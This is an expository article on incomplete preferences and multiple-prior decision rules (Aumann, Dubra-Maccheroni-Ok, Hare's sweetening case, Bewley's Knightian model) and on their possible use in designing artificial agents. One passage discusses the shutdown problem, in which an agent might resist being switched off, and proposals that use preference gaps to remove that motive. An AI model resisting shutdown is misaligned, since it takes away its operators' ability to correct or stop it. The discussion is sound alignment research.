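# Incomplete preferences and multiple-prior decision rules as alternatives to a single utility function for artificial agents

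## What does a single utility function assume about preferences?

Decision theory studies how an agent that cares about outcomes ought to choose, often without knowing which outcome will follow. Its standard form, expected utility theory, describes a rational agent using a utility function and a probability distribution. The utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and the probability distribution gives each possible state of the world a likelihood. The agent chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Frank Ramsey sketched the theory in 1926, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave part of it an axiomatic basis in 1944, and Leonard Savage published the best-known full version in 1954. It remains the default model of rational choice in economics and in much theoretical work on artificial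 agents.

Two departures from the standard theory of a single utility function date from the mid-twentieth century. One allows an agent to leave some pairs of options unranked. The other lets the agent make choices using a set of probability distributions instead of just one. Both now have a large technical literature, mostly about people, firms and governments. Whether either would be a usable design for a trained artificial agent is a newer question, and the answer depends first on what the standard theory assumes.

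### Preferences over lotteries and acts

The theory starts with a relation between options and derives utilities from it. X ≽ Y means that the agent considers X at least as good as Y. If X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not, the agent prefers X to Y. If both hold, it is indifferent between them.

Options are either lotteries or acts. A lottery gives outcomes with known probabilities, such as a 3/4 chance of a holiday in Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of one in Amsterdam. An act gives an outcome that depends on which state of the world is true, and the probabilities of the states may be unknown. For example, someone who goes for a walk without an umbrella will have a pleasant stroll if the day stays dry and a miserable one if it rains, but isn't given the probability of rain.

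Von Neumann and Morgenstern dealt with lotteries. Write pX + (1−p)Z for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise, where X and Z may themselves be lotteries. Their four axioms, with the last two in the form that Airiau and Grandi, in *Uncertainty & Decision*, use for teaching, are these:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. In other words, the agent prefers one of the two or is indifferent between them.
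- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers pX + (1−p)Z to pY + (1−p)Z, for any Z and any p above zero.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, make pX + (1−p)Z better than Y and Y better than qX + (1−q)Z.

Continuity means that, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is worth accepting for a given gain. Many people object to this when the bad outcome is death and the gain is $10. But Steele and Stefánsson (2020) point out in *Decision Theory* that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill.

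Independence has drawn more criticism. In an example that Maurice Allais devised in 1953, one of a hundred numbered tickets decides the prize. Many people would take a certain $2,400 over a gamble in which one ticket pays nothing, 33 tickets pay $2,500 and the other 66 pay $2,400. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble with the $2,500 prize. In each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same under both options, so independence implies that changing their prize should not change which option people prefer. This is probably the most famous objection to expected utility theory, but it is not an objection to completeness. An agent can satisfy independence and still leave some options unranked.

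The axioms imply that there is a utility function u such that X ≽ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y, where expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Suppose an agent likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery above, which gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) must be 3/4. If u(Amsterdam) = 1 and u(Cardiff) = 5 instead, then u(Bangkok) = 4, which carries the same information. The utilities therefore record which gambles the agent would accept, and the 3/4 comes from a break-even probability that the agent must be able to supply.

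Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), who formalised the proof for checking by computer in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, state that the axioms are necessary as well as sufficient for an expected utility function to exist. No alternative proof could therefore drop completeness. Any agent that maximises the expected value of one function has complete preferences, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger.

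If an agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a utility function and a unique probability distribution over states, so both its desires and its beliefs can be derived from its preferences. In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann reached a similar result with a shorter proof, using acts that yield a lottery in each state and so combine known and unknown probabilities.

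### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent that violates completeness has at least one preferential gap: a pair of options that it neither ranks nor is indifferent between. Like an indifferent agent, an agent with a gap favours neither option. Gustafsson (2022) concedes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if we take preferences that satisfy expected utility theory and replace every indifference with a gap, nothing practical changes without some further condition on gaps.

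The further condition concerns small improvements. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any improvement to one of them, however slight, should make the agent prefer it. If the agent has a gap between them, it may still prefer neither after a slight improvement. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley describes a traveller who cannot compare a scuba holiday with a safari. Adding $50 of spending money makes the scuba holiday better than it was, but not better than the safari. If the two holidays had been equally good, the extra $50 would have made the scuba holiday better than the safari.

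Three options capture the whole pattern. Let A be some outcome, let A-minus be a slightly worse version of it, and let B be something of another kind. The agent prefers A to A-minus and ranks B against neither. No single utility function u can represent these preferences:

1. The agent prefers neither A nor B to the other, so u(A) = u(B).
2. It prefers neither A-minus nor B to the other, so u(A-minus) = u(B).
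3. Hence u(A) = u(A-minus), yet the agent prefers A to A-minus, which requires u(A) > u(A-minus).

Treating the gaps in the agent's preferences as indifference would violate transitivity instead of completeness. If the agent were indifferent between A and B and between B and A-minus, transitivity would make it indifferent between A and A-minus, but it prefers A to A-minus. Aumann proved that a utility function can still represent incomplete preferences in a weaker sense. The function gives the higher number to the better option wherever the agent has a preference, but it also assigns numbers to options between which the agent has none.

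Gustafsson includes the small-improvement test in his definition of a gap. If every worsening of one option would create a preference between the two, he treats the pair as a case of indifference. Philosophers have also used the pattern to argue that rationality cannot require completeness, because such preferences look perfectly reasonable. Gustafsson and Espinoza objected that the argument's two main premises conflict. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued*, a 2011 reply, removes the conflict by modifying one of the premises. This dispute is about whether gaps are rational, and the test distinguishes a gap from a tie whichever side is right.

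Some also doubt that an agent that acts can have gaps in its preferences at all. Economists of the "revealed preference" school equate preference with choice. An agent facing two options must do something, so on this view its preferences are automatically complete. One participant in *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, an online exchange about utility functions for artificial agents, similarly argues that a gap is probably a fault in the model, because a real system facing a choice will do something, even if its implied preferences are strange.

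A single choice cannot show whether a system is indifferent between two options or lacks a preference between them, but many choices may. A system might always choose A over A-minus, yet waver between A and B, and waver in the same way between A-minus and B. A maximiser that assigned A and B equal utility would always choose B over A-minus, so an observer with enough trials could tell the two apart. The observer could not detect the gap, however, if the system always took B when it lacked a preference, because its choices would match those of an agent that likes B best. According to Steele and Stefánsson, most philosophers avoid this difficulty by treating preference as a judgement that explains choice and is distinct from it. The difficulty is harder to avoid for a machine that somebody has to train and test.

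### Why doubt completeness?

*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) calls completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. Aumann thought that, like some of the others, it fails to describe real people, but that unlike them it is also "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", as a standard to aim at. Some decisions are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex to judge honestly. In one of his examples, someone may prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, prefer the lottery when the odds are reversed, and still decline to name the exact odds at which the preference flips.

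That refusal is a problem for the von Neumann–Morgenstern construction, which needs the break-even point to fix the utility of the middle option. In the three-cities example, the traveller might be sure that a 70% chance of Cardiff is worse than Bangkok and that an 80% chance is better, but have no view in between. Then A is a 76% chance of Cardiff, A-minus is a 74% chance, and B is Bangkok. The traveller wants the extra two percentage points, but they don't settle the comparison with Bangkok.

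Gustafsson, who thinks rationality requires completeness, argues that it doesn't require a stored ranking of every conceivable pair. On his account, a preference is a disposition to arrive at a ranking if the question comes up, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing a table of sums. That seems a good reply to the worry about hypothetical cases. It is a weaker reply to cases where the agent has compared two options as carefully as it can and still finds neither option better.

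An agent may be unable to compare two options when its values conflict. Steele and Stefánsson mention a choice between a career as a dancer, which is better for creative self-expression, and one as a doctor in remote regions, which is better for serving a community. They also ask whether an agent must be able to compare making two more people literate with enabling two more people to reach the age of sixty. There may be no exchange rate between such goods, or only a rough one, and further reflection may not produce a precise one.

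Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in still requiring incomplete preferences to be extendible. By this they mean that the gaps can be filled without breaking the other requirements, transitivity in particular. The A, A-minus, B pattern meets this condition because B could be placed above A, below A-minus or between them, and each placement gives a complete, transitive ranking. The agent has no reason to adopt one of these rankings over the others.

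### Gaps from unknown probabilities

Besides the gaps that come from its values, an agent's preferences can also have gaps when it simply prefers more money to less but does not know the odds. The standard illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg. In the version that Econport, an online resource for experimental economics, describes, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and a bet on the right colour pays $100.

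The chance of red is 1/3. The chance of black could be anything from 0 (no black balls) to 2/3 (no yellow ones). One natural way to describe this state of knowledge is with a prior set, the set of all probability distributions that the agent treats as admissible; philosophers also call it a credal set. Here it contains every distribution that gives red 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 between black and yellow. If utility is simply dollars, each bet has a range of expected values over the set:

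| Bet | Red drawn | Black drawn | Yellow drawn | Expected value over the prior set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.33 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 to $66.67 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.33 to $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.67 |

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, noticed that reasonable people often prefer betting on red to betting on black, and also prefer betting on black-or-yellow to betting on red-or-yellow. No single probability distribution fits both preferences. The first implies that red is likelier than black. The second implies that black is likelier than red, because yellow pays the same in both bets. Ellsberg argued that such choices are deliberate and orderly. He suggested that people who make them act as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their best estimates, without expecting the worst.

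The urn also produces gaps in the preferences of an agent that prefers one bet to another only when it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the prior set. This is roughly the rule that Truman Bewley later built into a full model. Red has the higher expected value under some distributions and black under others, so the agent does not rank them. Raising the prize for red from $100 to $101 brings its expected value to $33.67, which is still well inside the range for black, so the agent still does not rank the two bets. The $101 bet on red is A, the $100 bet on red is A-minus, and the bet on black is B.

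The pattern is the same as the traveller's, but its source and remedy are different. Counting the balls in the urn would close this gap in preferences, but the traveller might still be unable to rank the holidays after any amount of inspecting coral reefs and lions. An agent may have both kinds of uncertainty together, and Steele and Stefánsson describe a general model that represents its attitudes with a set of probability–utility pairs.

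### Two departures that are easy to confuse

An agent with incomplete preferences violates the completeness axiom but usually satisfies the others. An agent with a multiple-prior decision rule replaces the single probability distribution with a set of priors and chooses by a rule that uses the whole set. The unanimity rule just described combines the two, which is perhaps why people conflate them, but either can occur without the other. For example, the traveller has a preference gap between two holidays whose outcomes are certain, so no unknown probabilities are involved.

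Conversely, some multiple-prior rules rank every pair of options. Maxmin expected utility scores each act by its lowest expected utility over the prior set and picks the act with the highest score. Red gets $33.33 and black gets $0, while black-or-yellow gets $66.67 and red-or-yellow gets $33.33. These scores reproduce both of Ellsberg's preferences, and because each score is a single number, they leave no preferential gaps. Red and red-or-yellow tie, for example, and an extra dollar on red breaks the tie, as the small-improvement test requires of indifference. A designer who wants an agent with preferential gaps would therefore need a different rule. Maxmin also gives up Savage's counterpart of independence, the principle that a state in which two acts pay the same should not affect how they compare.

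Designers of artificial agents came to care about completeness largely because of the argument that an agent must either satisfy the axioms or be exploitable through a series of trades. If the argument is right, one might expect any sufficiently capable system to end up maximising a single utility function, whatever its makers intended. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, an essay on a personal website, describes one reader's doubts about the argument, which arose partly because several partial proposals for the shutdown problem rely on agents that violate completeness. The shutdown problem is how to build a capable agent that will not resist when its operators switch it off. The rough hope is that an agent with a preferential gap between an earlier and a later shutdown would have no preference that gives it a reason to interfere. Multiple priors appeal for a reason more familiar in engineering. A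 trained system will meet situations where its data do not settle the odds, and its designers may want it to choose cautiously there without having to invent a probability.

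## How can incomplete preferences over lotteries be represented?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern suspected in 1944 that their theory could survive without completeness. They thought that dropping the axiom would lead to "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which would be more complicated and less satisfactory, and they did not develop the idea. In 1962, Aumann kept a single utility function but no longer required it to represent the agent's preferences exactly. Later authors returned to the vector idea and used a set of utility functions to represent the preferences exactly.

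### One function that leaves something out

Aumann's theorem concerns an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy transitivity, independence and a weak form of continuity. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, restate the continuity condition. Suppose the agent prefers every mixture of X and Y to Z, however small the share of X, as long as it is above zero. Then the agent must not prefer Z to Y itself. If there are finitely many prizes, these assumptions guarantee that there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries p and q:

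- if the agent prefers p to q, then p has a higher expected utility than q;
- if the agent is indifferent between p and q, then they have the same expected utility.

The function is linear in the probabilities, as in the standard theory, but both conditions are only one-way implications. The agent may not prefer p even if p has the higher expected utility.

The traveller in the earlier example can rank Bangkok against a 70% and an 80% chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise), but not against the chances in between. If u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, any value for u(Bangkok) strictly between 0.7 and 0.8 satisfies Aumann's conditions. If we pick 0.75, a 76% chance of Cardiff scores higher than Bangkok, although the traveller does not prefer it. Someone who knew only the three utilities could not tell whether the range of chances the traveller cannot rank against Bangkok runs from 70%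 to 80%, runs from 50% to 90%, or does not exist.

In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) consider this a major disadvantage of Aumann's approach. Maximising an Aumann utility leads to an acceptable option, meaning that the agent prefers no other available option to it. But there may be other acceptable options that the function alone does not identify.

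In a 1964 correction, Aumann called Theorem B of his 1962 paper "false as it stands" and gave two ways to repair it. The theorem is true if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, or if either of two stronger assumptions replaces the original continuity condition. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction. *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2019) corrects what the Econometric Society's *Online Comments* describe as "a minor error".

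### A set of functions that must agree

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok let the prizes form a compact metric space, which covers any finite list of prizes and also any closed interval of money, such as every amount from $0 to $100. They assume that the agent's preferences are transitive and that every lottery is at least as good as itself. Dubra and colleagues then impose two axioms:

- Independence: if p ≽ q, then λp + (1−λ)r ≽ λq + (1−λ)r, for any lottery r and any λ strictly between 0 and 1.
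- Continuity: if pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences of lotteries converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.

Their theorem is that preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when there is a closed, convex set U of continuous utility functions such that

p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U,

where E_p(u) is the expected value of u under the lottery p. This is a multi-utility representation. The agent prefers p to q when every function gives p at least as high an expected value and at least one gives it a higher one. It is indifferent when every function gives them the same value. It has a preferential gap when one function favours p and another favours q.

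Two utility functions are enough to represent the traveller's preferences. Both assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, but one assigns 0.7 to Bangkok and the other assigns 0.8. An 80% chance of Cardiff is at least as good as Bangkok under both functions and better under one, so the traveller prefers it. A 74% chance is better than Bangkok under one function and worse under the other, so there is a gap. Together, the functions recover both ends of the gap, 0.7 and 0.8, which the single value of 0.75 did not.

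The functions in the set can belong to different people. Dubra and colleagues mention bargaining coalitions, in which each member has a utility function and the coalition ranks two options only if its members do not disagree. The set can also be very large. For example, the set of all increasing utility functions over money represents an agent known only to prefer more money to less. Such an agent prefers one lottery to another only if the first gives at least as high a chance of reaching every amount and a higher chance of reaching some amount. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

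Many sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. If U contains u₁ and u₂, we can double u₁ or add 5 to u₂ without changing any comparison. We can also add the function u₁ + u₂ to the set, because whenever both functions favour one lottery over another, their sum does too. The set ⟨U⟩ consists of all sums of functions in U with non-negative weights, plus any constant, together with the limits of such functions. By the uniqueness theorem, U and V represent the same preferences exactly when ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩. If U contains only one function, this reduces to the usual freedom to choose the zero and unit of the utility scale.

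So there is no point in counting the functions in a set or comparing their scales. The representation does not fix how many units of u₁ are worth one unit of u₂, because a fixed rate would make every pair of lotteries comparable.

### The proof as a picture

The proof is geometric. With three prizes, we can describe a swap from lottery q to lottery p by how much it changes the probability of each prize. The three changes add up to zero, so two of them determine the third, and we can draw any swap as an arrow on a flat page. We call an arrow acceptable if it takes the agent from some q to some p with p ≽ q.

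Independence implies that only the direction of an arrow matters. Suppose r ≽ s, and suppose that p − q points in the same direction as r − s, so that p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive λ. Then:

1. Rearranging gives p + λs = q + λr. After division by 1 + λ, both sides are lotteries, and they are the same lottery.
2. Replacing r with s on the right-hand side cannot improve that lottery, by independence. So p mixed with s is at least as good as q mixed with s in the same proportions.
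3. The agent can ignore the common part s, so p ≽ q. This cancellation uses continuity as well as independence, because the independence axiom above only lets us add a common part.

The arrows for acceptable changes therefore form a cone, which in two dimensions is a wedge whose tip is the point of no change. The cone is convex because combining two acceptable changes gives another acceptable change. Continuity ensures that the cone includes its edges.

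Each utility function corresponds to a straight line through the tip. Arrows on one side of the line raise expected utility and arrows on the other side lower it. The side that raises it, together with the line, is a half-space. A function belongs in the representing set if its half-space contains the whole cone, since it is then consistent with all the agent's preferences. For any arrow outside the cone, we can draw a line through the tip with the cone on one side and the arrow on the other, because the cone is closed and convex. This line gives a utility function that belongs in the set but for which that arrow lowers expected utility. So the only arrows that don't lower expected utility for any function in the set are those inside the cone, as the theorem claims.

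If preferences are complete, then for every arrow, either it or its reverse is acceptable. The cone must then be an entire half-space (unless the agent is indifferent between everything), and only one line fits. If preferences are incomplete, the cone is narrower. A gap is an arrow that lies outside the cone along with its reverse.

With infinitely many prizes the space has infinitely many dimensions, and it becomes less obvious what it means for the cone to include its edges. Dubra and colleagues used a fairly strong continuity axiom and did not know whether a weaker one would do. McCarthy and colleagues answer part of this question. They work with mixture spaces, which are sets with an operation for mixing their elements, and which include lotteries as well as Anscombe–Aumann acts. Any multi-utility representation requires a condition called mixture continuity: if the agent prefers every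 mixture of X and Y to Z, however small the share of X, then Y must be at least as good as Z. (Aumann's condition only required that Z not be better than Y, so it allowed a gap between them.)

Independence and mixture continuity together guarantee a representation if the space has countably many dimensions, but not always if it has uncountably many, as the space of lotteries over infinitely many prizes does. McCarthy and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding an axiom called countable domination. It requires a countable list of ranked pairs such that the difference in value within any ranked pair is at most some finite multiple of the difference within a pair on the list. If an agent has only finitely many possible outcomes, independence and mixture continuity suffice without this axiom.

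### An example with two utility functions

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) describes someone choosing between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. Let u₁ measure pay and u₂ measure fulfilment. Let A be a career in law with utilities (3, 1), A-minus a slightly worse career in law with utilities (2.5, 0.5), and B a career in poetry with utilities (1, 3).

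| Pair | Pay (u₁) | Fulfilment (u₂) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A-minus | 3 > 2.5 | 1 > 0.5 | The agent prefers A |
| A and B | 3 > 1 | 1 < 3 | Gap |
| A-minus and B | 2.5 > 1 | 0.5 < 3 | Gap |

This is the small-improvement pattern again. A designer could simplify the agent by having it score careers by a weighted sum, with weight w on pay and 1 − w on fulfilment. The three careers then score 1 + 2w, 0.5 + 2w and 3 − 2w.

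| Weight on pay | A | A-minus | B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 | B, then A, then A-minus |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | A and B tie, then A-minus |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | A, then B, then A-minus |
| 0.625 | 2.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | A, then A-minus and B tie |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 | A, then A-minus, then B |

Every weight preserves the agent's only preference, for A over A-minus, but also adds a preference involving B that the agent lacks. B ties with A only if w = 0.5 and with A-minus only if w = 0.625, so no single weight makes B tie with both. Even a tie would represent indifference rather than a preferential gap.

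If both weights are positive, the sum is an Aumann utility, which respects every preference, including those over lotteries, but also ranks options that the agent left unranked. Dubra and colleagues prove that an Aumann utility always exists in their setting, even with infinitely many prizes, by adding up a sequence of functions from the set with weights that shrink fast enough for the sum to converge. An agent that maximised this sum might behave acceptably in any single choice, but the sum doesn't represent the gaps in the original preferences.

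### Should the agent take the sugar?

A multi-utility representation also settles some choices between gambles that at first look like preference gaps. The best-known case comes from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). In the version *Hard Choices Made Harder* presents, a fair coin has determined what is inside two opaque boxes. The possible prizes are A and B, one of which is a voucher for a skiing holiday in the Alps. The agent has a preference gap between A and B, and a small bonus does not close it. One box comes with the bonus. A-plus and B-plus denote the prizes with the bonus added.

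| Prospect | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | A-plus | B-plus |
| Plain | B | A |

If the coin landed heads, the agent is choosing between A-plus and B, and it prefers neither. If the coin landed tails, it is choosing between B-plus and A, and again it prefers neither. Yet independence implies that it should prefer the sweetened prospect:

1. The agent prefers A-plus to A, so it prefers ½A-plus + ½B-plus to ½A + ½B-plus.
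2. It prefers B-plus to B, so it prefers ½A + ½B-plus to ½A + ½B.
3. By transitivity, it prefers ½A-plus + ½B-plus to ½A + ½B, which is the plain prospect.

If the bonus adds 0.5 to each utility, then A-plus is (3.5, 1.5) and B-plus is (1.5, 3.5). The sweetened prospect has expected utilities (2.5, 2.5) and the plain one has (2, 2), so the sweetened prospect is better under both functions. Hare's own rule, prospectism, also selects it. Prospectism permits an option if the option maximises expected utility under at least one utility function that fits the agent's preferences, and the plain prospect does not do so under any such function.

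The step most open to dispute is in line 3, which treats "B on heads, A on tails" as the same option as "A on heads, B on tails". They are the same lottery because a lottery specifies the probability of each prize but not which side of the coin produces it. Someone who thinks an agent should compare prospects state by state will be less willing to accept this.

Francis and Gustafsson describe the dispute as a conflict between two principles. Stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of better outcomes. For example, if a fair coin is flipped, a gamble that pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails is better than one that pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails, even though the second pays more on tails. Under statewise maximality, the agent need not prefer one gamble to another if there is no state in which it prefers the first gamble's outcome. Stochastic dominance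 requires the agent to take the sweetened box, while statewise maximality allows it to take either. Francis and Gustafsson defend stochastic dominance, although they doubt that rational agents can have incomplete preferences.

A natural defence of the statewise view is that the agent will not prefer the sweetened box once it learns how the coin landed, so it need not prefer that box now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we cannot always defer to our better-informed selves. Suppose one bet pays A-plus on heads and A on tails, and another pays the reverse. The agent knows that it will not be indifferent between the results after the toss, but it should still be indifferent between the bets beforehand. A defender of deference needs to explain why it should work for a lack of preference if it fails for a lack of indifference.

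Another defence, which Francis and Gustafsson find in work by Miriam Schoenfield, is that we care about gambles only for the sake of their outcomes, and the agent knows that the sweetened box won't get it an outcome it prefers. One way to make this precise is to count a state as neutral whenever the agent prefers neither outcome, and to let the remaining states decide. That leads to a cycle. Take three equally likely states and three gambles:

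| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A-plus | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A-plus | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A-plus |

G₁ beats G₂ in state 1, G₂ beats G₃ in state 2, and G₃ beats G₁ in state 3. In each comparison, the other two states are neutral. The agent would prefer G₁ to G₂, G₂ to G₃, and G₃ to G₁, although all three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes. Francis and Gustafsson suggest that the agent should look instead at the considerations that favour each outcome. In the career version, the sweetened prospect adds a dollar of salary to each career. Considerations of fulfilment balance out across the two sides of the coin, and considerations of money slightly favour the sweetened prospect.

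They also give a direct argument for the disputed step. It relies on transitivity and on Savage's counterpart of independence, known as the sure-thing principle. The only other assumption concerns outcomes where one is at least as good as the other in every respect. For such a pair, the agent should not care which one it gets on heads and which on tails. Suppose the agent cannot compare an apple with an orange, but both are better than poison in every respect. Again there are three equally likely states:

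| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| H₂ | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| H₃ | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| H₄ | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping poison with a fruit, so the agent is indifferent between neighbours and, by transitivity, between H₁ and H₄. These two differ only in which state gives the apple and which gives the orange, so the agent must be indifferent to that swap even though it cannot compare the fruits. The same argument with A and B in place of the fruits shows that the agent is indifferent between "B on heads, A on tails" and the reverse. The sweetened prospect is better than the reversed one in both states, so it is also better than the plain one.

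This seems a strong argument, because its assumption about exchanges applies only where nothing is incomparable. A defender of statewise maximality would probably have to give up the sure-thing principle or transitivity. Francis and Gustafsson concede that transitivity may be less compelling once we allow gaps in preferences. But giving up either principle would be a problem for anyone who wants a multi-utility representation, which depends on transitivity and independence. Some of the puzzle remains, though, because *Hard Choices Made Harder* proves that no decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that are each plausible on their own.

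An agent that has gaps between outcomes may not have gaps between gambles on those outcomes. In an example from Francis and Gustafsson, one job offer is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, and the other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. An agent might not prefer the first package to either of the other two, yet prefer it to the coin toss, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days. So a designer who wants an agent to have a gap between two options would need to check the lotteries over their outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves.

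## How does Bewley's model handle unknown probabilities?

An agent facing Ellsberg's urn may know that it wants money and be unsure only of the odds. In 1986, the Yale economist Truman Bewley circulated a model of such an agent. He came to it through "exasperation and defeat" after trying to explain rigid wages and layoffs with the usual tools. The published version, *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), is named after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not.

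### Better under every prior

Bewley keeps essentially all of Anscombe and Aumann's assumptions about acts except completeness. In the simplest version of his theorem there are finitely many states, and payoffs are already in units of utility, so an act is a list of utilities with one entry per state. He assumes that:

- the agent prefers an act that pays at least as much in every state and more in some state;
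- strict preference is transitive, and the agent prefers no act to itself;
- preferences between acts satisfy independence;
- if the agent prefers f to g, it also prefers any act close enough to f;
- if an event has a known probability, a payoff of 1 on that event is equivalent to a sure payoff equal to the probability;
- once the agent learns that some event has occurred, only the payoffs within that event matter.

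There is then a closed, convex prior set Π such that

the agent prefers f to g if and only if E_π(f) > E_π(g) for every π in Π.

Every prior in the set agrees with the known probabilities and gives every state a positive probability. So the theorem applies to Ellsberg's urn only if the agent knows the urn holds at least one black ball and one yellow ball. The proof uses the same geometry as the proof of the multi-utility theorem. The acts that the agent prefers to a payoff of zero form a convex cone, but the lines through its tip correspond to probability distributions instead of utility functions.

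A fuller version of the theorem also derives the utility function. This version assumes that the agent can rank any two lotteries once it knows the state, and that the ranking is the same in every state. Gaps in the agent's preferences can then come only from its beliefs, and they disappear if Π contains a single distribution.

In Bewley's model, an act f is at least as good as an act g when the minimum of E_π(f) − E_π(g) over the prior set is not negative (*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, 2025). Maxmin expected utility instead finds each act's worst case separately and compares the two. If Bewley's rule used the maximum of the difference instead of the minimum, f would be at least as good as g whenever some prior supported that ranking. The resulting relation is complete but not transitive.

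### Buying prices, selling prices and missing bets

Suppose an agent's priors put the probability of rain anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. A ticket pays $100 if it rains, and the agent's utility is linear in dollars, so the ticket's expected value ranges from $30 to $50. Buying it for $29 raises expected utility under every prior, so the agent prefers to buy. Buying it for $31 lowers expected utility if the probability is 0.3, so the agent does not prefer to buy. If the agent already owns the ticket, it prefers to sell at $51 but not at $49.

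The agent therefore buys a $1 ticket only at a price below the event's lowest probability in the prior set, and sells one only at a price above the highest. With a single prior, these two limits are equal. If there are only two states, the event's lowest and highest probabilities determine all the agent's preferences. With more states they may not, because prior sets of different shapes can have the same lowest and highest probability for every event.

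Bewley thought that the gap between the prices could explain why people bet so little. Suppose two people have the same aims, information and constraints, and their problem has a unique best solution for any given prior. If they choose differently, the standard theory implies that they have different priors and should be willing to bet with each other. But people often disagree about decisions and seldom bet outside casinos and racecourses. Bewley doubted that this is because each suspects the other of knowing more, since people are usually so fond of their own decisions.

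In Bewley's model, disagreement does not always lead to a bet. If a second agent's probabilities for rain run from 0.4 to 0.7, that agent buys below $40 and sells above $70, so there is no price at which one agent would sell and the other would buy. If the second agent's probabilities run from 0.6 to 0.8 instead, it will buy from the first at any price between $50 and $60.

A theorem of Samet's, which Dana and Riedel (2010), in *Intertemporal Equilibria with Knightian Uncertainty*, extend to infinitely many states, gives the general condition. Each agent has a convex, compact prior set. There are side bets that add up to zero in every state, and that give every agent a positive expected gain under all its own priors, exactly when no single distribution belongs to all the sets. Agents that share even one distribution therefore have no bet that all of them want, however much they differ otherwise.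 (Risk-averse agents may still want to trade in order to share risks.)

The same condition arises in group decisions. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) builds on a 2016 result about groups whose members have Bewley preferences. A group that respects unanimous preferences can take every member's tastes into account only if the members share at least one probability distribution.

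### Why inertia?

So far, the model identifies which changes are improvements but doesn't determine what to choose. Its maximality rule excludes a plan only if another available plan is better under every prior. This usually leaves many plans, so two agents with the same preferences and options may choose differently. Market equilibria are also not uniquely determined. Dana and Riedel show that if we give each agent any one distribution from its prior set, every equilibrium of the resulting standard economy is also an equilibrium of the original one.

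Bewley therefore adds an inertia assumption, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. At any price between $30 and $50, an agent without the ticket does not buy it, and an agent with the ticket keeps it. He considers his emphasis on this assumption the new part of his paper, since Aumann and several statisticians had already proved versions of the representation theorem.

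Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", not a requirement of it. An agent could just as rationally pick a plan that it cannot compare with the status quo. In his view, a rational agent's behaviour serves its preferences where it has them, but not all its behaviour has to come from preferences. An agent that switches between options it cannot rank is erratic, but it isn't failing to pursue any of its goals.

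Most of the model's testable predictions come from inertia. Ellsberg's experiments do not test the model, because Bewley's agent cannot rank the two bets in either of Ellsberg's pairs and so could choose either bet. A better test would check whether people exposed to harm from an event of unknown probability offer less for insurance than unexposed people demand for providing it. Cettolin and Riedl, in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, instead use choice tasks in which some patterns of choice are consistent with Bewley's preferences but not with any model that assumes completeness. They report evidence for such preferences.

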